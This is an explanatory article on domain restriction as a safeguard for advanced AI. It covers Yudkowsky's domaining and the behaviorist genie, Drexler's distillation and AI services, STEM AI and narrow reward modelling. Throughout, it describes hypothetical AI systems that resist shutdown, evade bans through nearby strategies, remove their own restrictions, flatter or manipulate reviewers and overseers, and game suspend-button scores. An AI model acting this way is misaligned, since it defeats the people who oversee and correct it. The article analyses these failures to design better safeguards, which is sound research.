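# Domain restriction as a safeguard for advanced AI, and how it is tested for hidden failures

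## What is domain restriction, and what was it meant to prevent?

Domain restriction is a proposed safeguard that confines a very capable AI system's actions, knowledge or reasoning to the subject area its task requires. An AI that develops better batteries needs to know a lot of chemistry, but it does not need to know who can switch it off or what might persuade that person to leave it running. The idea is that if the system does not deal with such matters, a large class of accidents cannot begin.

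Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, developed the idea of domain restriction mainly in the 2010s. Many of the early texts come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many of the entries on alignment. These writers were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and reason about more or less any subject, and they mostly regarded restriction as a second-best option. Mateusz starts from a similar outlook in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a later essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, and considers which options remain if neither a long pause in AI development nor a full technical solution to alignment looks likely to arrive in time.

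### Actions, knowledge and reasoning

A restriction on action limits which machines a system can operate, which accounts it can open, and which files it can change. A restriction on knowledge limits what the system has learned, for instance by keeping a subject out of its training material. A restriction on reasoning leaves the knowledge in place but limits what the system does with it. Such a system might know many facts about its operators but not reason about them while designing a battery. Imposing one of these restrictions does not impose the others. For example, a system without a network connection may know a great deal about networks, and a system that knows nothing about the law can still act illegally.

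In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky writes of limiting an AI's "material and cognitive powers", and he sees trouble in limiting the cognitive ones. A general system doesn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same machinery, so nobody can strengthen one and weaken the other. Knowledge is also hard to separate, because most facts bear on other facts. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone would build an AI that predicts the whole world extremely well except for the contents of one basement. In trying to predict everything else accurately, the AI would probably develop something that was not strictly a model of the basement but served the same purpose. His mathematical example is a superb mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid the digit-sum test, which quickly settles the question, and somebody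 might still ask it to multiply 3 by 111. He allows that a practical exclusion could be much looser than this and still be good enough.

### The broom and the cauldron

The fear behind these proposals is that an AI could cause harm while carrying out a modest order. The standard illustration comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and ends up with a flooded workshop. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by the institute's then director, Nate Soares, the broom runs a program. The program assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, predicts the expected score of each available action, and picks an action that scores high. The score does not depend on how much water ends up on the floor. A person would care about that and much else,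 and Soares gives example scores of minus 10 for a flooded workshop, minus a million for a death, and plus 0.2 if the result is funny. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yudkowsky (2016) quotes in *The AI Alignment Problem*, described the general problem. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

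A subtler fault lies in the word "expected". In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, the broom gets a more careful order, to have the cauldron at least 90 per cent full by 1 p.m. This order still puts no limit on the broom's effort, even though it concerns one cauldron and a few hours, and no outcome scores higher than 1. The broom ranks plans by their expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron will be full enough in time. A sound reasoner never puts such a probability at exactly 1 (statisticians call this Cromwell's rule), since the broom's camera may be faulty, or an error in its memory may have produced a false record of the water level. If the probability is 99.9 per cent, one more bucket might raise it to 99.91, and a second broom to 99.95. The score doesn't penalize the extra effort, so there is always a better plan, and the broom stops only when it runs out of means.

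The repair is to have the broom accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out, and then stop. This gives the job an end, but gaps remain. Flooding the whole workshop also meets the 0.95 threshold, and the order doesn't cover what the broom does after 1 p.m. The order in Soares's version also lacked a deadline and a sufficient level of certainty, and neither order specifies how long the cauldron must stay full or limits the effort the broom may spend on it. The broom's internal routines can have the same omissions. A routine that improves the broom's use of memory as far as possible has no end point, even when the errand does.

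A bounded task is one that a system can finish with limited time, space, knowledge and effort. Arbital's definition includes time, space and effort. Yudkowsky added knowledge in a list of safety principles that he wrote for a co-written online novel and announced in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. This addition connects bounded tasks to domain restriction, because if a task requires only certain knowledge, the builders can limit the system to that knowledge.

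### Why a small job might call for large means

A system told to fill a cauldron might overfill it, but that failure still only involves carrying water. The larger worry is that a system with a small job would use means unrelated to the job's subject. This could happen because many different goals make the same means useful, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares three machines: one makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, and one keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible. Their end states have almost nothing in common, yet all three do better with more energy, and the last would build a fortress around the button and stockpile supplies to repair it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the usual list of such means, which includes matter and energy, computing power, knowledge of the world, better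 technology, and staying in operation with one's goals unchanged.

A system can have a reason to protect itself without having an urge to survive, just as people buy plane tickets to get somewhere without having a drive to buy tickets. In Russell's example, a robot fetching milk takes the safer of two paths because it can't bring the milk home if it is wrecked. The off-switch is the same sort of hazard for the broom, because if someone switches it off at noon, the cauldron will probably not be full at one.

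Arbital names an exception to the default that the thesis describes. An agent would have reason to gather only the minimum its task requires if it is penalized for large effects and can satisfy its goals in a bounded region with bounded effort. Developers have to engineer such an agent deliberately, and the default applies again if they fail. Domain restriction is part of this engineering.

Philosophers dispute how strong the default is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines informal defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always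 tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without substantive information about its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the case for restriction is stronger for systems with greater reach. Part of the case holds even if Thorstad is right, because a system can do harm without seeking power over anybody. The broom floods the workshop because its score omits the floor and it has no rule for stopping.

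### An AI for limited orders

A Task AGI is a generally capable AI that carries out a series of limited orders from its users and pursues no open-ended goals of its own. Bostrom calls such a machine a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term aims on its own judgement. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the test case of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. Most of the difficulty is in getting the machine to do only that. It should not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, build self-replicating painters that carry on after the cars are done, or acquire more resources and abilities than the painting needs. A Task AGI might well work unsupervised until the job is finished, although the name suggests a passive tool to many people.

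Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking this kind of machine is easier to make safe. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided it recognises when something is ambiguous. Its tasks are limited in space and time. Its builders can limit its abilities, because a limited task does not require the most powerful machine possible. And a safe way of doing one valuable task may be much simpler to specify than all of human value, which a sovereign would have to get right. Domain restriction is one way of limiting abilities. It has no obvious counterpart for a sovereign, because an AI with open-ended aims for the whole world has no domain to stay inside.

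Yudkowsky expected even this easier problem to be extremely hard. A genie also poses a danger that a sovereign mostly does not, because whoever gives the orders holds unusual power, and faces its temptations, for as long as the machine is in use. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the method. In his replies to Arbital, he proposed that people judge the individual steps a system suggests, so that it learns from their rejections to avoid huge side effects. Researchers would work only on the problems that learning fails to solve. He considered it an empirical question which problems those would be.

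### Whitelists and blacklists

Builders can set any of these boundaries with a whitelist, which allows only actions listed as permitted, or a blacklist, which forbids only those listed as dangerous. A whitelist therefore blocks actions that nobody thought of, while a blacklist lets them through. For example, a blacklist might forbid the broom from flooding the workshop or breaking its own switch, but still let it build a second broom. A whitelist that only allowed it to carry water from the well to the cauldron would prevent this. Computer security experts have long preferred whitelists for the same reason.

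The difference grows as an AI becomes more capable. A blacklist reflects the powers that a system had, or that its builders imagined, when they wrote it, and the Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact* warns that such a list becomes more vulnerable once the AI can affect new things. A ban may also just divert a system to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the most similar plan that the ban's wording does not cover. For example, an AI required to have an off-switch may build helpers without one.

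Alex Turner's post *Worrying about the Vase* describes an agent that limits its side effects with a whitelist of permitted changes. The agent divides its surroundings into objects and keeps a probability distribution over what each object is. When its own actions shift those beliefs in a way the list doesn't permit, it receives a penalty proportional to the shift. Turning a vase into shards is not on the list, so the agent avoids breaking vases even though nobody told it to. The list can become very long, however. Allowing the agent to repaint tiles might require separate entries for red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. If the agent can instead generalise from a few entries, its safety depends on how well it generalises.

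### Neighbouring safeguards

Physical confinement, or boxing, restricts the channels between a system and the outside world, but not what the system may know or think about. According to Arbital's *Boxed AI*, the central difficulty is finding a channel that carries information useful enough to matter but gives the system no way to manipulate the people who read it. A penalty on side effects depends on how much a system changes the world, regardless of subject. Settling for adequate solutions, which alignment researchers call mild optimisation, limits how hard a system searches but not where it searches.

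Proposals usually combine domain restriction with bounded tasks, side-effect penalties and mild optimisation. Combining them makes sense because these measures can go wrong alone. For example, an AI that minimises its side effects might freeze everything within reach to stop it from changing. Yudkowsky's list for the novel includes the other three measures along with "domaining", his name for having an AI learn only what its task needs and run most of its searches inside one domain at a time. Boxing is not on the list, but a builder could also box a restricted system.

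### Cannot, does not consider, told not to

Someone who watches a broom carry water all morning without going near its off-switch cannot tell whether the broom is unable to interfere with the switch, never considers it, or has orders to leave it alone.

A system that *cannot* do something lacks the means or the knowledge to do it. The broom has no arm that reaches the switch, or no information that a switch exists. As long as that remains true, the switch is safe however bad the broom's goals are. It may not remain true of a general learner, which can pick up or work out what its builders left out, as the basement example suggests.

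A system that *does not consider* a subject may have the knowledge and means to act on it, but never includes it in its plans. Yudkowsky's principle is "don't run the search", as opposed to making sure the search returns the right answer. MIRI mentions applying this to the off-switch by limiting the system to whitelisted domains that exclude the question of whether anyone will shut it down. The system then never weighs a plan that involves the switch, so no conflict between a rule and a goal arises. This protection lasts only while the system's own reasoning doesn't fill the gap, so Yudkowsky asks for an AI that also does not want to model the excluded subject. At the end of 2015, he knew of nobody who had investigated how to build one. The essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the gap would not survive. In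 its scenario, a capable AI notices a strange block in its own thinking, suspects that a hostile party planted it, and removes it out of loyalty to its makers. This is a single imagined case, as its author concedes, but it shows how a system with good intentions might undo the safeguard.

A system that is *told not to* do something still has the means and knowledge to do it, and can still consider the forbidden plan. The order may be an instruction in words or a term in the system's score, and its effect depends on how heavily it is weighted against the goal and how well its wording fits the situation. In MIRI's example of a broom filling a cauldron, a suspend button is added to the score, so the broom gets full marks for a full cauldron while the button is off and for being suspended while it is on. This gives the broom a reason to get someone to press the button if being suspended is the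 easier way to get full marks, or to keep people away from the button if filling the cauldron is easier. The broom could also meet the literal definition of "suspended" while a helper it built keeps carrying water.

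## How were the early proposals supposed to keep an AI inside its domain?

### Goals of limited scope

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered narrowing the AI's goal itself, which he called domesticity, rather than adding a suspend button to an otherwise unchanged goal. The builders would give the AI final goals that concern only a small part of the world, so that it has no reason to interfere with the rest. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, compares this to the domestication of dogs and cats, which lost the drive to harm their owners over many generations. Bostrom argues that nobody can specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general without settling every trade-off in every situation that could arise, but that specifying how it should behave in one particular situation might be feasible. The builders could then motivate it to act only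 "on a small scale, within a narrow context" and in a few permitted ways.

The usual example is an oracle, a system whose only final goal is to answer questions correctly. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion post for a reading group on the book, notes that domesticity complements physical confinement, because the builders could confine the AI and also design it not to want to escape.

Even an AI with a modest goal can have reason to acquire a lot of machinery. An oracle with a hard question, for example, has a better chance of answering correctly if it acquires more computers. One member of the reading group was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity easier than writing down human values, since Bostrom had explained earlier in the book how an AI told to make exactly ten paperclips might cover the universe with computing equipment. As with the broom, one more check always makes success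 slightly more certain. The builders would have to give the AI a measure of "small" that agrees with their own, which Danaher calls a significant engineering challenge. Domesticity also restricts only the AI's motives, so if the builders get the goal slightly wrong, the oracle still has all its knowledge of the people who run it.

### An empty learner and metered lessons

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed limiting what an AI system knows. The proposal was meant for an emergency in which AI systems can already rewrite other AI systems into better ones, nobody can tell what goes on inside them, people will use them anyway, and no adequate solution to the alignment problem is ready.

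His method, intelligence distillation, applies the AI's talent for improving AI to an unusual target. He writes that talent as an operator:

Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI until it scores well on the metric. A metric that rewards performance produces a smarter system. Drexler instead has the initial AI rewrite a copy of itself under a metric that rewards small size, provided the product still passes a broad set of tests. He measures size by minimum description length (MDL), roughly the length of the shortest specification from which someone could rebuild the system. He left open how to define this in practice, since it depends on which ready-made algorithms the specification may draw on. The product receives lessons before the tests, so it needs the ability to learn, but building in anything the lessons could supply only makes it bigger.

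Distillation would remove vocabulary, for example. A dictionary is bulky, easy to install later and impossible to guess, since a learner with no language data can't tell whether to produce Chinese or English. Infants learn to speak without starting with any words. Distillation would also remove history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron. Drexler expected the remaining knowledge to fall within the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. Plans for acting on the world would also tend to disappear, because a specific plan has to contain facts about the world that the tests don't require.

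A scheming system might hide a plan inside machinery that it needs for the tests. Drexler answered that the distilling AI could build new, compact machinery for the same job, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it. This works only if the distilling AI is not part of the scheme, so Drexler assumed either that the ability to improve AI arrives before the system becomes dangerous, or that developers can return to an early, harmless version and proceed from there.

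The developers then teach copies of the empty learner one specialty each and control what information each copy receives, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft would get lessons in structures, heat and aerodynamics, but none in language or politics. Developers can audit these lessons even if they can't read the trained system. Once a specialist is competent, a second distillation can remove its ability to learn. Its tasks may still carry information about the outside world, so the developers start each task from the same saved state (checkpoint/restart). They can keep useful results in a catalogue of theorems, circuits or mechanical designs, so later work can build on earlier work without any specialist accumulating other memories.

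Drexler did not think these techniques could ensure safety alone. A capable learner may infer facts that its lessons left out. The limits of what it can infer are sometimes clear, but he thought they could be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the lessons include samples of everyday knowledge. Specialists that are each safe can also be dangerous in combination. Designing a circuit requires reasoning from ends to means, which differs only by degrees from the reasoning used in strategic planning, and he did not know where on that scale the danger begins.

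The plan also depends on separating knowledge from the ability to learn. Drexler noted in 2015 that machine learning already kept a compact learning program separate from gigabytes of data. Today's large language models, however, get much of their ability to pick up new tasks from the same text that gives them their knowledge. Drexler allowed that the two could be entangled and expected distillation to separate them, but he described no experiment in which it had done so.

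### Many services in place of one agent

Four years later, Drexler (2019) put more weight on limiting the task. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of job, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or designing a machine part. Developing new services is itself one of the services. Together, the systems could do anything a general agent could, without any single system needing to do everything.

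Drexler argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and so not to a service, which finishes when it delivers its result. A system that translates one sentence gains nothing from influence next year, however intelligent it is. He knew that a narrow subject is not enough. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had remarked to him that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

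Drexler proposes an objective that penalises the system for using computing resources and for causing unintended effects. Stronger optimisation then makes the system narrower, because an ability that the task doesn't need adds to the penalty without improving performance. Well-optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In the broom example, the bucket that raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent adds 0.0001 to the score, so any larger penalty per bucket makes the broom stop. But the penalty has to cover the right things. If it leaves out water on the floor, the highest-scoring way to fill the cauldron may still be to flood the workshop.

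Advice is a harder case, because an adviser that aims at good results has a reason to manipulate its client into following the advice. Drexler would score the adviser on the expected value of the outcome given that the client accepts:

E(value of outcome | client follows the advice)

This quantity doesn't include the probability that the client accepts, so the adviser can't raise it through persuasion. The adviser only works out the options and their costs, benefits and risks. Drexler warned that competition could undermine this arrangement if clients choose the advisers with the most appealing messages.

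In 2019 Drexler still listed metering, distillation and restarts as available controls, but he no longer thought that a bounded task always needs bounded knowledge. A first-rate translator has to know about human motives, sports, cultural references and technical subjects, even though it only turns one string of text into another. The protection here comes from training that rewards good translation and penalises everything else. This is weaker than ignorance in one respect, because the system still has the knowledge if the training goes wrong. Drexler suggested monitoring which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request for help with making neurotoxins could trigger a warning.

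He admitted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that services working together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also admitted that a collection of services that can build any kind of system can build a dangerous agent for someone who asks for one.

### STEM AI and the agent that halts

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020), then a research fellow at MIRI, asked how well such restrictions would work for systems trained by machine learning. Hubinger judged each proposal partly on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if a system pursued the objective it was trained on. Inner alignment is whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective.

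STEM AI is a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which are methods for examining a trained model's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Much of the expected benefit comes from keeping information about humans out of the training, which should make the model far less able to trick them.

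Hubinger doubted that the objective itself was safe. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably have a use for resources and influence, which would put it in conflict with humans. The design's safety therefore depends on the model never considering anything outside its subjects. He showed that even this would not be enough, because a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still create other models that think about forbidden ones. For example, finding a better search algorithm is a legitimate computer science problem, but the algorithm the model finds may not be restricted in the same way.

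He saw two possible fixes. Developers could try to prevent the model from running any optimisation process of its own, or they could ensure that every such process is myopic, meaning that it chooses outputs by a fixed standard without considering their later consequences. He hoped that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce, but he was unsure which was right.

Narrow reward modelling uses an agent's training experience to set the limits of its domain. People give feedback on the agent's behaviour in one particular problem or environment. Developers use this feedback to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find a given behaviour, and they train the agent to score highly on it. Hubinger's version adds a detector for unfamiliar states. The agent learns to halt when its situation differs too much from those in its training, so it never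 has to rely on what it learned where that may not apply. People also inspect the agent and the reward model with transparency tools.

The training data determine what the detector permits, so nobody has to write out a whitelist. A broom that learned its job in a dry workshop would stop once water covered the floor, even if no one had thought of floods. But the protection is only as good as the detector. Hubinger notes that the reward model must be correct wherever the agent *believes* it is on familiar ground, and it is uncertain how hard such a detector is to train. The agent might also learn to fool the people who give the feedback, and they would have to notice this without the AI's help. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, since the broom's own off-switch may be a familiar object in the workshop where it trained.

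### Domaining

Yudkowsky's list of safety principles dates from 2022. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, the list is from the novel *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, in which a world has plans for a limited AI in case of an emergency, with every safeguard its people have come up with by then. In *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky says he was writing the list in a single afternoon.

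Domaining is the last item in the list's summary that the characters would try to build in. Its first half is that the AI should work out only what it needs to know for its task, which Yudkowsky also calls epistemic whitelisting. Its second half is that most searches should stay inside one subject. A search is any process in which the system generates and tests candidates, such as molecules, plans or explanations.

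Yudkowsky's reason is that many of the threats come from reasoning across domains. A search through chemistry returns molecules, and a search through what is known about the operators returns predictions of their behaviour, but a search through both can return plans that use an operator to get a molecule. In his example, an AI working out how to build the head of a molecular manipulator should not be reasoning about its model of the operators at the same time. Domaining alone allows the AI to have such a model, but under another principle on the list, behaviorism, the builders should keep the AI from modelling minds in accurate detail.

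Domaining would not work without bounded tasks. Limiting an AI to "only what it needs to know" sets no limit if its task is unbounded, because nearly any fact might make success a little more likely. The broom could justify studying plumbing, then the water company, then the company's managers. Yudkowsky applies the bound at every level of the system's thinking. For example, a system that has to list members of a category stops after ten, and one looking for a strategy searches until it finds an adequate one or five minutes have passed. He also suggests using separate instances of the AI for separate stages of a job where possible, so that none looks beyond its own stage.

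The builders set a domain's limits by whitelisting, which means listing the subjects that a search may cover. They then don't have to foresee every way a search about chemistry could lead to the people in the building.

A search confined to chemistry can't detect that its product would poison a river, so Yudkowsky wants separate safety questioners to check for effects outside the search's domain. One might check, for example, whether a plan made with only one day in view has large consequences over the following year. These questioners may cover a broader domain than the components that devise solutions, but they only answer yes or no and trigger simple warnings. The AI doesn't use their answers to shape its solutions, because the search could then end up selecting plans that the questioners fail to object to rather than harmless ones. For a similar reason, a questioner must not run the same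 algorithm that the solution-finder uses to look for safe solutions, since both would then miss the same things.

The list contains aims but no methods for achieving them. Yudkowsky remarks that low impact is much easier to name than to define mathematically when the AI is learning its own model of a complicated world. The same difficulty applies to defining a domain. His characters think it unwise to build even this limited AI merely as a precaution. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that he thought a list of principles was the wrong level of abstraction for building or thinking about such a system. He would rather study how a system was produced or how it operates, and find the features that lead it to accept correction.

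### Designing a molecular tool

Suppose a chemist asks an AI to design the tip of a molecular manipulator, a tool that can pick up a single molecule and place it elsewhere. The AI might notice that its simulations are slow and that more computers would speed them up. It might then notice that laboratory experiments would give better answers than any simulation, that a certain manager decides who gets laboratory time, and that this manager responds well to flattery. All of these thoughts help with the job, and the early proposals would interrupt them at different points.

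In the engineering architecture Drexler sketched in 2015, the chemist talks to an interface specialist that handles the user's language and the field's vocabulary. This specialist passes diagrams and performance criteria to a second specialist, which turns them into a formal description of a physical problem. Design generators then propose tips, and evaluators score them using a simulation service. A curator files the best ones in a catalogue.

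The generators have never been taught about managers or flattery, they have no human language, and they output only engineering specifications, so they should never start thinking about how to flatter a manager. They also work with the computing resources assigned to them, and the restart erases anything extra they picked up from the chemist's request. The remaining risk comes from combining them with the interface specialist, which does know something about its user. The safety of the whole system depends on how little of that knowledge reaches the generators and how little they send back besides designs.

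STEM AI would put all the engineering into a single model. It would learn nothing about the manager from its training in physics and chemistry, but it might still think of getting more computers, since computer science is among its subjects. If it began to consider where it was running and who could give it more hardware, the transparency tools should reveal this, and the developers would have to step in. The weak point Hubinger identified could appear in the product, because a manipulator needs a control program, and a STEM AI that never thinks about the outside world could write one that does.

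With narrow reward modelling, chemists would rate the agent's designs in a simulator until the reward model matched their judgement. The agent would halt if it came across something unlike its training, such as a network connection or a message from the manager. This would stop it from wandering further outside its domain, without anyone having to inspect its reasoning. But it might also halt during its intended work, because a tip that no chemist has imagined is unlike the examples they rated. The developers would have to set the detector so that it tolerates unfamiliar molecules but still halts the agent in unfamiliar situations.

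Yudkowsky's AI might have knowledge of both the laboratory and the manager, but its search would cover chemistry and mechanics without drawing on its knowledge of people. It would stop at the first adequate tip, which removes most of the reason to acquire more computers. A separate check would then assess whether the finished tool would have large effects over the next year, and warn the operators if so. Because this design depends least on keeping the AI ignorant, it could be used for jobs that involve people at some stages. A leak would also do the most harm in this design, because a search that crossed the boundary would already have access to the knowledge it needed.

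### No separate module for cars

All of this assumes that builders can tell where one domain ends and another begins inside the system. Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* that a general system has no separate modules for cars and planes that its builders could weaken. He adds that the builders would need a good picture of the system's processes to know which abilities can be limited separately. He mentions the popular idea of making an AI unambitious by leaving out "drive" or "emotion", which presumes parts that a standard goal-directed agent doesn't have. And since greater ability is useful for almost any purpose, the builders would have to act in many places at once to prevent the system from strengthening itself.

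The difficulty is greatest for domaining, which requires partitions inside a mind that is already general. Drexler replied that it is misleading to start from a single all-purpose system and ask how to divide it, because engineers build structured systems by combining components. A self-driving car has a vision component and a planning component because people built them separately. The most capable systems may well have a module for cars if they are built this way, but they won't if they come from training one large model on everything.

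His own 2015 plan falls between these cases, since the specialists all begin as copies of one general learner. A copy that has studied only planes doesn't know about cars, but nothing in its design would stop it from learning about them if it received the information. The second distillation is meant to prevent this by removing the ability to learn, which also leaves the specialist unable to learn anything new about planes.

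## Why did several proposals single out knowledge of human minds?

Drexler's metered lessons, STEM AI and Yudkowsky's list of safety principles all restrict what an AI knows about people. This matters more for safety than restricting its knowledge of music, for example, because people judge the AI's work, correct its mistakes and decide whether to leave it running. An AI that knows a lot about geology might use that knowledge to do harm, and if it also knows a lot about its operators, it might be able to get them to accept flawed geological work.

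### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's fullest version of this idea is the behaviorist genie. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for a Task AGI, and "behaviorist" refers to a school of psychology that studied what people do without theories about what goes on in their heads. The genie could understand matter and technology deeply but have only a crude model of a chemist who uses it. It might expect the chemist to type a request and read the answer, but have no idea what the chemist would find flattering.

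The restriction is meant to prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers and to prevent mindcrime, Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of sentient beings that exist only inside a computation. According to Arbital, even an efficient model of a whole range of possible people, rather than an exact copy of one person, might contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. If an AI ran a thousand such models to predict a committee's vote and then deleted them, it might have created and ended a thousand conscious lives.

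The restriction is also meant to keep the genie from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, because a detailed model of a powerful mind might let that mind's aims influence the AI running the model. The genie should also find it somewhat harder to improve itself if it understands little about minds, including its own.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to leave out of an AI than knowledge of aliens. Nobody has seen aliens, so the rest of the AI's picture of the world doesn't depend on them. But humans affect nearly everything on Earth, and the builders would need to know whenever the AI was modelling a person, even if its official subject was traffic or the price of copper.

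Arbital describes two kinds of design. In one, the AI detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and passes it to a set of permitted models. This might require a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation contains no person. The test would have to cover everything the AI might think and have no loopholes, yet pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work. In the other design, the AI runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself, and human monitors must whitelist each new subject. They never approve manipulating programmers as a subject. The monitors would have to be very vigilant, especially if the AI tried to open a new domain for modelling humans once per second and somebody had to check each attempt by hand.

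Yudkowsky acknowledged that the restriction was very severe. It rules out several obvious ways to teach an AI what people value, even for limited orders, and leaves most of the other work of making a genie safe still to be done. He still considered it one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer without making it too weak to matter. An unsigned commenter under the entry would be shocked if people accepted such a loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety, and finds it hard to imagine an AI that stays under control until it starts thinking about people. In the commenter's view, such a fault would suggest that something was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

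### Independent audits

Knowledge of people can cause trouble even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI asked researchers to put more effort into designs that work without human models. A human model is whatever inside an AI lets it predict what people think, want or will do. Their main argument is about how much people can learn from their own approval of an AI's work.

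Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a team that wants to use an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The team is not completely sure that the AGI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from a fake city and then from more outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the team should trust the designs more if the AGI was built without human models. Knowledge of its reviewers would give the AGI a special means of making a bad design look good, which a system that knows only about transit lacks. A design that merely looks good may also be easier to compose than one that is good.

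A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all the designs are good, whichever system produces them, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. The system without a human model makes mistakes that have nothing to do with what reviewers tend to overlook, so they approve only 10 per cent of its bad designs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved design is good is

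P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

The other system has learned what reviewers overlook, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs:

P(good | approved) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Approval raises the team's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent in the first case, but only from 50 to 53 per cent in the second. If reviewers approved bad designs as often as good ones, their approval would not change the team's confidence.

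The equal starting point may be unfair to the second system, since an AI that understands passengers might design better transit. For 90 per cent of its approved designs to be good, eight out of nine would have to be good before anyone reviewed them. Human models might improve the designs that much, but the team would then be relying on the quality the review was meant to check. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later worked at DeepMind, agreed that fewer independent audits would increase the risk, but he thought this mattered far less than getting the AI's design right.

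Kumar and Garrabrant express the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Human modelling increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the reviewers' judgement, which makes the review less independent. They compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a worse measure of what the student knows. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter compares human approval to a test set, the data that machine learning researchers hold back from training so they can check the result fairly.

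Avoiding human models doesn't solve the problem completely. If the team rejects a flawed design, it will probably adjust the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. With the invented numbers above, a system that produced only bad designs would have a 10 per cent chance of approval on each attempt, but a 65 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten independent attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people audit and debug the system, whereas a system with a human model can, every time it searches for a design, favour those that people will approve of.

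### What a bug could do

Their second argument is that a bug is more dangerous in a system that knows what people want. Suppose the builders intend to give an AI a bounded task but accidentally make it pursue an objective without limit. If the objective is solving puzzles, people may die because they are in the way. If the objective refers to human preferences and has the wrong sign, the AI might deliberately bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

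OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training a version of GPT-2, one of its early language models, on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a penalty, which kept the language natural. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished.

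A faulty system could also use a good model of human psychology to predict what its overseers would miss. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to the design could turn one into the other. Their argument is about an AGI that makes plans. One reader thought it sounded like magical thinking, because a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will be solved is not close to building a master criminal. That objection seems right for a model that makes no plans.

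Their remaining points are less important. Outsiders could pressure an AI that cares about human values by threatening what humans value, but Shah replied that he would still prefer such an AI to one that doesn't share human values. Besides mindcrime, they worry that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

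### Can a useful system avoid human models?

Shah accepted much of this reasoning but not the conclusion. He argued in the Alignment Newsletter that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so the systems need a lot of information about what to do. In a longer comment on the post, he measured this information in bits. Each bit halves the number of behaviours an AI might still choose, so 20 bits can pick one out of about a million. A general preference for plans with small side effects provides only a few bits. An AI that received and correctly interpreted all the bits needed to do what people want would understand people very well, even if nobody had deliberately given it a human model. An AI with fewer bits would be less useful, and Shah expected people to use other methods instead.

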